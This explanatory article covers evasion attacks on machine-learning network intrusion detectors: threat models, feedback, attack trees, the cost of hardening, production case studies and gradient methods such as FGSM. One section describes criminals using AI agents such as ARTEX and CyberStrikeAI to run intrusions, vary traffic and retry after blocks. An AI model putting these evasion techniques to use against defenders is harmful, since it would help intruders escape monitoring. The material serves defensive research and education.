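# Evasion attacks on static machine-learning intrusion detectors, and what monitoring and updating do about them

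## What a learned intrusion detector does

An intrusion detector is software that monitors a computer or network and raises an alert when activity there resembles an attack. A product that also tries to stop the attacks it detects is called an intrusion prevention system. Research on intrusion detection dates to about 1980. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2007, describes the job as monitoring events and analysing them for signs that someone has violated a security policy or is about to. NIST released a draft revision in 2012 but later retired the draft, so the 2007 edition is still the latest.

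Some intrusion detectors run on a single machine and read its logs. A network intrusion detector examines traffic between machines, usually copied at a boundary such as the link to the internet. In a learned detector, a classifier decides whether the input is harmless or malicious, using patterns extracted from training examples rather than written rules. An intruder can evade it by altering the attack until the classifier labels its traffic harmless.

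### From packets to an analyst

Suppose malware on an office laptop contacts a server run by the intruder every ten minutes to fetch instructions. Each contact is a connection made of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. A packet has a header, which holds addresses and other delivery details, and a payload, which holds the content. The content is usually encrypted, so a detector that searches payloads for suspicious text can't read it.

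Many detectors therefore work from flow records. A flow record is a summary of one connection, written by a router or a monitoring device. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) describes the two common formats, NetFlow and IPFIX. Both identify a connection by five items (the two addresses, the two port numbers and the protocol) and attach statistics to it. Encryption, privacy rules and the speed of modern networks all push operators towards these summaries, but they leave out the content of the traffic. For the laptop, the record might show a connection of four seconds, with 12 packets and 1,900 bytes going out and 10 packets and 2,400 bytes coming back.

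Software then turns the record into features, the numbers and categories the classifier uses to judge the flow. Some features copy a field of the record, such as the duration. Others combine several, such as the average number of bytes per packet. Information the features leave out cannot affect the decision. El Mahdaouy and colleagues point out that most learned detectors classify every flow on its own, although the evidence of a real attack is often spread across many flows and several machines. The most suspicious thing about the laptop, for example, is its ten-minute rhythm, which cannot be seen in any single record.

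The classifier computes a score from the features, for instance a number between 0 and 1, where a higher number means the flow more closely resembles the malicious training examples. The operator sets a threshold, and the detector raises an alert for any flow that scores at or above it. If the threshold is 0.70, the detector raises an alert for the laptop's connection, which scores 0.83. If the connection scored 0.69, there would be no alert, and usually nobody would ever look at it. The threshold fixes a decision boundary, a surface in the space of all possible feature values that separates flows the detector classifies as malicious from those it classifies as harmless.

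NIST's *Guide* notes that an alert typically gives only basic information, and that the person who receives it has to go back into the system for the rest. In a larger organisation, that person works in a security operations centre, a team that watches the alerts from all of the organisation's security tools. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which junior analysts sort the incoming alerts, more senior ones investigate those that seem serious, and a third tier searches for intruders whom no alert has revealed.

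Software now does part of the sorting as well. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) evaluates AI agents, built on large language models, that examine alerts and decide which ones an analyst should get. At this step, a miss is an alert about a real attack that the agent dismisses. The paper argues that the miss rate must be read together with the workload, because an agent that dismissed everything would leave analysts no work and miss every attack. The agent's misses add to the detector's. If the detector catches 99 attacks in 100 and the agent forwards 95% of those, analysts receive about 94.

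### Signatures, anomalies and labelled examples

Signature-based detection compares activity with a list of patterns from known attacks. It raises few false alarms but misses anything the list does not cover. In an example from NIST's *Guide*, a signature for an email attachment called "freepics.exe" does not match "freepics2.exe".

Anomaly-based detection builds a profile of normal activity and raises an alert when something departs from it. The profile might record that web traffic takes 13% of the bandwidth during working hours. This method can catch attacks nobody has seen before, but it also flags rare but harmless activity, such as a large file transfer that maintenance staff run once a month.

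Supervised intrusion detection trains a classifier on flows labelled harmless or malicious, then uses it to classify new flows. The classifier can recognise a variant of a known attack without an exact match, as long as the variant's features resemble those of the training examples.

The categories overlap in practice. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) treats machine learning as an addition to intrusion detection generally, meant to reduce its dependence on experts who write and update rules by hand. An anomaly detector can also be learned. Like a supervised classifier, it compares a score with a threshold, so an attack may evade it by scoring just below that threshold.

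### Two error rates, and why most alerts are false

Two numbers describe how well a detector does at a given threshold. The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of malicious inputs that raise an alert. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless inputs that raise an alert. Harmless inputs usually far outnumber malicious ones, so even a low false-alarm rate can leave an analyst spending most of the day on false alarms.

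A hypothetical network has 1,000,000 flows a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would raise 99 alerts on the malicious flows and about 1,000 on the 999,900 harmless ones, so about 9% of its alerts would be real.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Write *p* for the share of flows that are malicious, *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate. Then

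share of alerts that are real = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

In the example *p* is 0.0001, so even a perfect *D* adds only 0.0001 to the sum, while *F* is multiplied by 0.9999. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% increases the share of alerts that are real from 9.0% to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its value increases that share to about 50%.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test by its accuracy without considering how rare its target is. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrated the problem with a small installation that had 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, a rate of one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records would mean that only two-thirds of its alarms were real. At one per 1,000, about 2%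 would be real.

Axelsson also claimed that operators stop believing a device that is usually wrong. The evidence came from power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had yet run the experiment with security staff. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a relevant 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues, in which participants judged simulated alarms, 32% of them real. Those who had practised on a set where 52% were real caught more threats and mistook fewer false alarms for threats than those who had practised on a set where 12% were real.

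The invented detector is also rather good by published standards. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that machine-learning detectors mostly still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, and only exceptionally 1 in 1,000. The effects are visible in operations centres. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured the alerts at one real centre, and Ndichu and colleagues report that about 0.01% of its daily alerts were linked to a true attack. The exact figure may not hold at other sites, but wider surveys show a similar pattern. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that large organisations receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many of them leave nearly half uninvestigated. Attacks can therefore be missed in practice even when the detector raises an alert that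 a laboratory test would count as a detection.

Better models would not remove all of this. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21, and found that most of the alarms they complained about were benign triggers, in which the tool correctly recognises activity that has a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator scanning the organisation's own network.

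All this limits how far an operator can lower the threshold. The next table continues the invented example with three settings of the same detector.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Medium | 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Low | 100% | 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

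Lowering the threshold from the medium to the low setting catches one more malicious flow but produces 9,000 more false alerts. Few teams could investigate that many, so the threshold stays fairly high. An intruder's traffic can therefore look somewhat suspicious and still avoid an alert, as long as it scores below the threshold.

### Detectors that stay the same and detectors that change

A static detector keeps the model and threshold it was deployed with. In a dynamic detector, operators or an automatic process retrain or adjust the model during use. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) distinguishes between updating online, as new traffic arrives, and updating on a schedule.

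The reason to update a detector is concept drift, a change over time in the traffic or in what counts as malicious that makes a trained model less accurate. Staff change their habits, suppliers update their services, and attackers try other methods. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) notes that most network intrusion detectors are nonetheless built on the assumption that traffic keeps the same statistical properties.

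Some researchers use the term "concept drift" more narrowly. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) reserves it for cases where the meaning of the behaviour changes, and calls a mere change in how often known behaviours occur data drift. The distinction affects whether an operator can detect the change from traffic alone. If a company moves its files to an online storage service, large uploads become common, and a chart of the traffic will show it. Suppose instead that the company's technicians stop using a remote-access program in the same month that an intruder starts using it, about as often. The flow records look the same as before, but the correct label has changed, and no statistic computed from the traffic alone will show that. Both kinds of drift leave the operator with a boundary that no longer separates harmless from malicious traffic as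 well as it did.

### Evasion, poisoning and an older trick

In an evasion attack, the intruder changes malicious activity so that a trained detector classifies it as harmless. Poisoning corrupts the data used to train or retrain a detector. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) places poisoning in the training stage and evasion after deployment, when the model is fixed. Attacks differ widely in how much the intruder must know about the detector.

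A static detector can be poisoned only before deployment, by malicious traffic that slipped unnoticed into its original training data. A dynamic detector is retrained repeatedly, and each retraining is another opportunity for poisoning. NIST's *Guide* described this problem in 2007 for anomaly detectors whose profiles adjust themselves. An attacker begins with a little malicious activity and slowly increases it until the profile treats it as normal. Static profiles, by contrast, go out of date.

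The word evasion had an earlier meaning in network security. Ptacek and Newsham (1998) pointed out in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* that a network detector only watches packets go by. It has to predict what the receiving computer will do with each one, but the packet does not contain enough information for that. For instance, a computer that has run out of memory discards packets that a detector elsewhere on the network has already counted as delivered. Operating systems also differ in which faulty packets they accept. An attacker can exploit these differences so that the detector reconstructs one conversation while the target computer receives another. Ptacek and Newsham's attacks worked against all four commercial systems they tested, which were among the most popular at the time.

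The cure for that problem is to make the detector process traffic exactly as the target does. According to NIST's *Guide*, most products could already do this for the common tricks by 2007. Against the evasion of a learned classifier it achieves nothing. Here the detector and the target computer agree on every packet, and the flow record is an accurate description of what happened. The classifier simply gives that accurate description a low score. (A learned detector can suffer from the older trick as well, since a misread packet also produces wrong features.)

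With no parsing error to repair, a defender can either train a model whose decision boundary is harder to cross and then leave it alone, or monitor the detector in use and change it when something seems wrong, though an attacker may influence those changes. The question is how much safety each approach provides.

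## Which attackers to plan for

How much safety either approach provides depends on the attacker. Someone who can test attacks on their own copy of a detector has a better chance of evading it than someone who alters traffic at random. Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, a written description of the attacker that a defence has to withstand. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capabilities. For an intrusion detector, it is worth adding feedback, meaning what the attacker can learn about the detector's decisions.

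### Goal, knowledge and capabilities

In the example of the infected laptop, the intruder wants the malware to stay in contact with its server without triggering an alert. This is an attack on integrity, because the detector still works on everyone else's traffic and gives a wrong answer only where the intruder needs one. Other attackers might try to make the detector useless (an attack on availability) or to copy the model or its training data (an attack on confidentiality). Stating the goal concretely shows what the attacker can't give up. A thief who wants 50 gigabytes of files can send them slowly or in pieces, but still has to send all of them.

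Researchers usually classify attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's internal parameters. A gray-box attacker knows part, such as some of the features, and a black-box attacker knows nothing about the internals. Papers use these labels loosely. Some give black-box attackers unlimited access to the model's answers. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) object that others assume the attacker knows exactly which features the detector uses, and argue that such an attacker is not black-box.

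In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) consider five factors separately: access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the trained model, feedback from the detector, and whether the attacker changes the traffic itself or the numbers computed from it. They assume the intruder already controls a machine inside the monitored network.

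The trained model sits on a closely guarded machine, and an intruder who takes over that machine has easier options than subtle evasion. Training data is nearly as hard to reach. An organisation that builds its own detector keeps the data on a restricted machine, and a vendor keeps it on its own network, from which an intruder could attack every customer. An intruder could change the features directly only by controlling the software that computes them. Guessing the features is much easier, because nearly every detector reads packets or flow records. An experienced intruder will assume that duration and byte counts matter, and will often be right. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the most realistic attacker changes real traffic with partial knowledge of the features, no training data and no feedback. Such an attack takes only average skill and little money.

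### Why feedback matters most

Anyone can upload a picture to an online image classifier and get a label back. An attacker can upload a thousand slightly different versions of a picture, keep the changes that move the result toward the one they want, and end up with a picture that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier also returns a score, the search is faster, because the attacker can see the score fall long before the label changes.

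An intrusion detector sends its alerts to a console that only the security team reads. Suppose the intruder makes each of the laptop's contacts with the server a little longer. The connection goes through whether the detector scores it 0.83 or 0.65. If nobody disconnects the laptop, the intruder can't tell whether the detector raised no alert or the alert is among the thousands that analysts have not opened.

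Tests also cost the intruder something, since each one puts more suspicious traffic on the network. Apruzzese and colleagues expect a careful intruder to spread them over days or weeks, which gives the defenders longer to notice. They identify three situations in which an intruder does get feedback:

- The detector feeds a system that automatically blocks malicious traffic, so the intruder can see which connections fail. This arrangement is common, but the intruder has to work out that the detector caused the block.
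- The intruder gets into the detector's console or logs, which normally only administrators can open.
- The organisation uses a commercial product, and the intruder buys the same one and tests against it in private. That requires finding out which product it is and imitating the target's network.

Automatic blocking stops attacks sooner, but it also shows the intruder which attempts failed, so this feedback belongs in the threat model.

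Grosse and colleagues found a similar gap between research and practice in AI systems generally. They surveyed 271 people who build or run such systems and concluded that all six attack types they examined were relevant in practice, but that research often assumed attackers could do more than is realistic. In particular, research on black-box evasion assumed far more queries than real systems allow. They also point out that some attacks need few queries, so limiting queries does not remove the risk.

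### The attack tree

elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed evasion attacks on learned intrusion detectors published since 2022 and arranged what an attacker would need as an attack tree. The root of such a tree is the attacker's goal, and each branch breaks it down into requirements. At an OR node any one of the requirements below is enough. At an AND node the attacker needs all of them. The difference matters a great deal: an attacker with an even chance of meeting each of four independent requirements has a 15 in 16 chance of meeting at least one, but only a 1 in 16 chance of meeting all four. (Those numbers are only an illustration. elShehaby and Matrawy assign no probabilities and simply mark which requirements look doubtful.)

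Their tree has two main branches. In one, the attacker makes a feature-space change, altering the numbers the classifier reads. This requires access to those numbers, which an outsider doesn't have, and current knowledge of the model and of which features can be changed. In the other, the attacker makes a problem-space change to the packets. Access is much less of an obstacle here because the intruder controls the infected machine, but the altered packets must still form a valid connection and carry out the attack. The attacker also has to work out which packets would produce the desired features and deal with any other features that change as a side effect. Most of the requirements of the feature-space branch apply too, because the classifier still uses the features.

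They also sort the practical obstacles into three main groups. The first is the attacker's knowledge, including the difficulty of querying a detector. The second is the "space" of the attack, which covers the limits on the features and the risk that changing a packet breaks the connection or the attack. The third is change in the detector. After retraining, a model may no longer match what the attacker learned about it. They tested this idea with three days of daily retraining.

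The tree describes an attacker who calculates a change in advance. An attacker who tries a change without knowing whether it will work can skip many of the tree's requirements. This approach is the first of the routes that elShehaby and Matrawy consider partly feasible.

### Three partly feasible routes

**Blind changes.** An intruder on an infected machine pads packets with small random amounts of meaningless data, without knowing anything about the detector. The attack still works and the connection stays valid, but a random change can raise the score as easily as lower it. Padding might move the laptop's connection from 0.83 down to 0.68, under the threshold, or up to 0.90. The effect also differs between types of model, and some changes make no statistically significant difference. elShehaby and Matrawy still consider this the most practical approach, and they expect retraining to have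 little effect on it because it doesn't rely on knowledge of the old model.

**Indirect signs.** The attacker can't see the detector's output, so they look for traces of its behaviour in response times, processor load or dropped packets, and gradually adjust the traffic. These signs also vary with network load and hardware, which the attacker doesn't control. Collecting enough of them takes a lot of computation and a long stay in the network, which raises the chance of discovery. Detectors usually read a copy of the traffic, which doesn't delay the original, so response times would reveal little about them.

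**Surrogate model.** The attacker collects traffic from infected machines, trains a surrogate model on it, and looks for changes that fool the surrogate, hoping they will also fool the real detector. elShehaby and Matrawy examine an attack of this kind that Debicha and colleagues designed against botnet detection. It changes only duration, packet counts and byte counts, all of which an intruder can influence, but it assumes that the attacker has half of the real detector's training data. An attacker can't get that much labelled data by listening to traffic on a few infected machines. Even with good data, an attack that works on the surrogate may fail against the detector.

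The word "impractical" in the paper's title is therefore stronger than its findings, which support only the narrower point that most published attacks assume more than an outsider is likely to have. elShehaby and Matrawy do not claim that learned detectors are safe, and they write that these three routes "could potentially be lethal".

### Do real intruders use these methods?

Much of the research on evasion uses gradients, which show how a detector's score would respond to a small change in each feature. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a position paper by Apruzzese and co-authors from universities and industry, argues that real attackers use simpler methods that work well enough. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, Apruzzese's group could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients to evade a real system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks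 on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to intrusion detectors and concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks take a lot of resources and bring little benefit.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because a successful evasion produces no alert and may never enter an incident record. Even if investigators later found the traffic, they could hardly tell whether the intruder had calculated the padding or guessed it. The economic argument is stronger. Many large organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated, and an intruder who can rely on that has little reason to build a surrogate model.

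Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) make the economic case more formally in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They compare an ordinary model with a hardened one, which resists evasion but makes more ordinary mistakes. Write *A* for the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* for the share of inputs that are evasion attempts, and *z* for the accuracy lost by hardening. Assume that every attempt fools the ordinary model and that all errors cost the same. Leaving aside the cost of training, hardening is then worthwhile only if

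*z* < *A* × *p*

If the original model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are evasion attempts, the hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile. Intrusions are far rarer than that. On the invented network with 100 malicious flows in a million, hardening would be worthwhile only if it lowered accuracy by no more than about 0.01 percentage points, even if every malicious flow were an evasion attempt.

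But missed intrusions do more harm than false alarms, and Raff and colleagues accept that the difference can be orders of magnitude. If a successful evasion does *r* times as much harm as an ordinary error, the limit on *z* becomes *rpA* / (1 − *p* + *rp*). With *r* at 1,000, the same network could give up about 9 percentage points. That might mean 90,000 more false alerts a day, which no security team could handle. The calculation therefore depends heavily on the estimate of *r* and leaves out the limit on analysts' time.

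Raff and colleagues also examined eight supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the US non-profit MITRE. They found a reason to discount nearly all of them. In some, the attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal, or no plausible motive. Others took place only in a laboratory, or were carried out by researchers who reported the weakness to the company. One was a real crime, in which fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face check and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues argue that a better identity check, with no machine learning, would have prevented most of the risk.

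Their selection favours their conclusion somewhat, because they left out ATLAS cases that relied on human effort alone. If real attackers prefer simple methods, the omitted cases include some of those most relevant to a defender. They rate white-box evasion as impractical, but gray-box and black-box evasion as realistic, assuming that the attacker can submit inputs and see the results. That assumption fails for most intrusion detectors, so the risk should be lower than their rating implies unless the detector blocks traffic or the attacker has a copy of it. They advise governments, banks and suppliers of machine-learning products to take the threat more seriously than other organisations do.

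### Tests against production systems

The best evidence on the other side comes from Gmail, which checks attachments for known malware and then uses a classifier called Magika to identify each file's type, so that a PDF goes to a scanner built for PDFs. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on Magika meant to send malware to the wrong scanner. Google had published the model, and Gmail was running the same version, so this was a white-box attack. It used gradients to make Magika misidentify 90% of files across seven common formats, changing at most 13 bytes per file while keeping the files valid and their harmful functions intact.

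With Google's permission, they then sent a malicious PDF through the whole Gmail pipeline to a second account they owned, and it arrived. This was a single demonstration under favourable conditions: they had picked a file that popular antivirus scanners already missed, and had removed its extension so that Gmail would not route it by name. Still, it shows that a gradient attack can be practical against a deployed product.

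Nasr and colleagues also measured how much having the published model helped attackers. With ten changed bytes, an attack prepared on the actual model succeeded 90% of the time. When the target was a version retrained from a different random starting point, an attack prepared on one surrogate succeeded 35% of the time. Attackers who trained several surrogates made up much of the difference. Google has since deployed a stronger defence, and a well-resourced attacker must change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time against it.

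The ATLAS cases closest to this subject are less conclusive. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS records, labels the following four as exercises, meaning that researchers rather than criminals carried them out.

- PromptRiskDB's *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic* comes closest to network intrusion detection. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks evaded a model that looks for malware contacting its server. They had built that model themselves, on data similar to that behind the company's product. The AVID vulnerability database carries the same account.
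- PromptRiskDB's *Botnet Domain Generation Algorithm (DGA) Detection Evasion* describes how the same company's researchers got past a detector of the throwaway web addresses that malware generates.
- PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* concerns an antivirus product. Outside researchers found a string of text that, when added to a malicious file, made the product treat it as harmless.
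- PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* concerns a commercial email filter. Researchers built a copy of its model and used what they learned to get malicious emails past the live system.

An early version of the list, the *Case Studies Page*, described its contents as "real world attacks on production ML systems". Some of the systems were in production, but the description is misleading about the attackers. In the cases that reached a live product, they also had access or information that outsiders rarely have against an intrusion detector. Cylance sold its software to home users, so anyone could study it. Proofpoint's filter left information in the emails it processed, which helped the researchers build their copy. In another ATLAS case, PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a red team (security staff who play the attacker) already had the target model and its data and could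 check its attack inputs through an exposed interface.

The catalogue is still growing, but mostly with threats to AI agents and language models, which Cunningham and Dotter (2026) emphasise in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. They report more than 20 new case studies and describe a new filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. The filter should make it easier to tell a laboratory result from an established threat.

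### What AI-run intrusions change

In the second half of 2026, criminals and state-backed groups began using AI agents to run large parts of their intrusions. Two tools, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, feature in most reports of these intrusions. Both were designed for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays someone to attack it and report the weaknesses.

On December 1, Microsoft published the most detailed case, an AI-assisted intrusion at an unnamed internet provider. According to Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026), the attacker was querying subscriber records seven minutes after the first recovered command, and within 13 minutes had planted remote-control scripts on three more servers. When direct outbound connections failed, the attacker set up another path within minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer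 Data in Minutes* reports that Microsoft found the techniques largely familiar but the speed new, and could not establish that the AI had worked without human direction.

Attempts have also become cheap. According to an FBI alert quoted by Decipher, attackers using ARTEX mostly choose low-cost Chinese models. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon recorded a campaign that used stolen access keys to AI services to pay for the search for more keys.

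These attacks are often noisy. Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed logins against 327 accounts in one automated password-guessing campaign in October, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains*. The attempts peaked at 2,900 a minute, and none succeeded. Ankura (2026) describes a June intrusion in which a script apparently written by AI let the attacker put speed ahead of stealth. Microsoft also found that the rapid retries at the internet provider left a large behavioural footprint.

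Some evasion is also documented. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that ARTEX users can vary details such as the source address or the text a browser uses to identify itself to get past static or simple signature-based detection. Neither change would affect a classifier that ignores addresses and judges encrypted connections by their size and timing.

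We can only infer whether intruders will use the same tools to search for traffic that a learned detector misses. Easy repetition would help most with blind changes. If each random variation had a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* variations succeeds would be 1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 64% for 20 attempts. But those 20 attempts would also produce 19 alerts on average, all about the same machine. The real chance of success is probably lower, because variations of one attack resemble each other and will tend to fail together. Without feedback, the intruder also would not know which variation had worked.

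Automatic blocking would remove that last difficulty. The operation at the internet provider already responded to blocked connections by trying something else, and an agent could do the same against a detector that blocks what it catches. Agents may also reduce the need for specialists. Nasr and colleagues note that malware writers often lack the skills to construct evasion attacks, and an agent could supply some of those skills.

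Capability tests don't settle which attackers to plan for. *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that two AI models took over an entire simulated company network in a 32-step attack, but the network had no defenders, so the models had no detector to evade.

### Four attackers

Most operators should plan first for the opportunist and the persistent outsider. An organisation with a commercial detector should also plan for an attacker who has a copy of it, although Apruzzese and colleagues expect only skilled and highly motivated attackers to obtain one. An insider's knowledge depends mostly on their job.

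| Attacker | What they can realistically know | Feedback | Evasion to plan for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist, who uses ready-made tools on many targets | That there is probably a detector, but nothing specific about it | Failed logins and blocked connections | None, or random variation at high volume |
| Persistent outsider, who controls a machine inside the network for weeks | Likely features, guessed from published research, and the traffic of the machines they control | Blocked connections and visible reactions by the defenders, both hard to interpret | Slow, deliberate changes to timing and volume; perhaps a surrogate model trained on limited data |
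| Insider | Ordinary staff: what normal traffic looks like in their part of the organisation. Security staff: possibly the features, threshold and training data | Ordinary staff: little. Security staff: the alerts themselves | Ordinary staff: activity that resembles routine work. Security staff: changes aimed just below the threshold |
| Attacker with a copy of the product | How the product behaves as sold, but not the target's settings or anything the model learned from its traffic | Unlimited in private, with no certainty that the target's detector will respond the same way | Changes rehearsed on the copy and then used against the target in a few attempts |

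## How an attack is moved across the decision boundary

An intruder looks for a version of the attack that still does its job and scores below the detector's threshold. An intruder with a private copy of the detector can calculate how to change the attack, while one without a copy mostly has to guess. Researchers describe the search as a constrained optimisation, which means making one quantity as small as possible while certain conditions hold.

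### Evasion as a constrained optimisation

Write *x* for the features of the original attack, *x*′ for the features of the changed version, *g*(*x*′) for the score of the changed version and *T* for the threshold. The attacker's problem is then to

minimise *c*(*x*, *x*′), subject to *g*(*x*′) < *T* and *x*′ in *A*(*x*)

The cost *c* can represent effort, delay, or damage to the attack's purpose. *A*(*x*) is the set of changes that leave the attack working. For network traffic, this set is much smaller than the feature space because many combinations of features cannot occur in a real connection. If no change in *A*(*x*) brings the score below the threshold, the attacker can't evade the detector, however much they know about it.

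An invented detector with two abstract features, *a* and *b*, shows how this works. Its score is

0.8*a* + 0.6*b* − 1

and it raises an alert at 0 or above. The decision boundary is therefore the straight line on which 0.8*a* + 0.6*b* equals 1. An attack at (2, 1), meaning *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, scores 1.2. The table shows four ways of changing it, with the cost measured first as the straight-line distance moved and then as the sum of the changes to the two features.

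| Change | *a* | *b* | Score | Alert? | Straight-line cost | Summed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 1.20 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Lower both features | 1.0 | 0.25 | −0.05 | No | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Lower only *a* | 0.45 | 1 | −0.04 | No | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Lower only *a*, which must stay at 0.8 or more | 0.8 | 1 | 0.24 | Yes | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Keep *a* at 0.8 and lower *b* as well | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.06 | No | 1.30 | 1.70 |

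If the attacker can change only *a*, the score is 0.8*a* − 0.4, so *a* must fall below 0.5 to avoid an alert. If the attack stops working when *a* is below 0.8, a working attack scores at least 0.24 and still raises an alert. But if the attacker can also change *b*, then with *a* at 0.8, any value of *b* below 0.6 avoids the alert.

The smallest change that reaches the boundary also depends on how the attacker measures size. Measured by straight-line distance, the smallest change lowers both features in proportion to their weights and reaches the boundary at (1.04, 0.28). Measured by the sum of the changes to the two features, it lowers only *a*, which has the larger weight.

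### From spam filters to gradient search

This way of stating the problem comes from research on spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs and gains. Every change to a message has a cost, and an email that passes the filter but no longer sells the product is useless to a spammer. The adversary looks for the "minimum cost camouflage", the lowest-cost version that the filter accepts, and leaves the message unchanged if that version costs more than getting past the filter is worth.

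Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the adversary knew everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that unrealistic and let the adversary only submit inputs and see the resulting labels. They proved that if a linear classifier has continuous features, the adversary can get as close as they like to the easiest evasion with a manageable number of queries. When difficulty is measured as a weighted sum of the changes, they showed, it is enough to change the one feature whose classifier weight is largest relative to the difficulty of changing it. In the example, that feature is *a* if both are equally hard to change. If *b* were half as hard to change, the rule would favour *b*, but *b* would have to fall below −1, so an attacker who can't make *b* negative would have to change *a* too. The query method matters less for intrusion detectors, because outsiders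 can rarely see their decisions.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, turned the problem round. Their attacker sets a limit on the size of the change and looks for the lowest score within it:

minimise *g*(*x*′), subject to *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *d*<sub>max</sub>

Here *d* is the distance between the original and the changed input, and *d*<sub>max</sub> is the largest distance the attacker is willing or able to move the input. The reason for the reversal is that a defender can adjust the threshold slightly to catch an attack that has barely crossed the boundary, but this won't catch one with a much lower score.

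They tested the method on detectors of malicious PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. Each feature counted how often one keyword appeared in the file's structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal might break the file. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. The search raised the feature with the most favourable weight to its upper limit, then moved on to the next, much as in Lowd and Meek's rule.

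### Following the gradient

Biggio and colleagues used the gradient to choose their changes. The gradient gives the rate at which the score changes with each feature. For the two-feature detector it is (0.8, 0.6) everywhere, because the score is linear. In a neural network it varies from place to place, but anyone who has the model can calculate it with little computation.

The best-known gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It changes every feature once, by the same amount:

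*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub> *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

- *x* is the original input and *x*′ the changed one.
- *J* is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.
- *θ* stands for the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training.
- *y* is the correct label, which for an attack is "malicious".
- ∇<sub>*x*</sub> *J* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of the input.
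- sign keeps only the direction of each number in that gradient, as +1, −1 or 0.
- *ε* is the size of the change to each feature.

For a malicious input, the loss rises as the score falls, so FGSM moves each feature in whichever direction lowers the score. In the example, both features go down by *ε*, and the score becomes 1.2 − 1.4*ε*. When *ε* is 0.8, the score is 0.08 and the detector still raises an alert, but when *ε* is 0.9, the attack moves to (1.1, 0.1), scores −0.06 and passes undetected.

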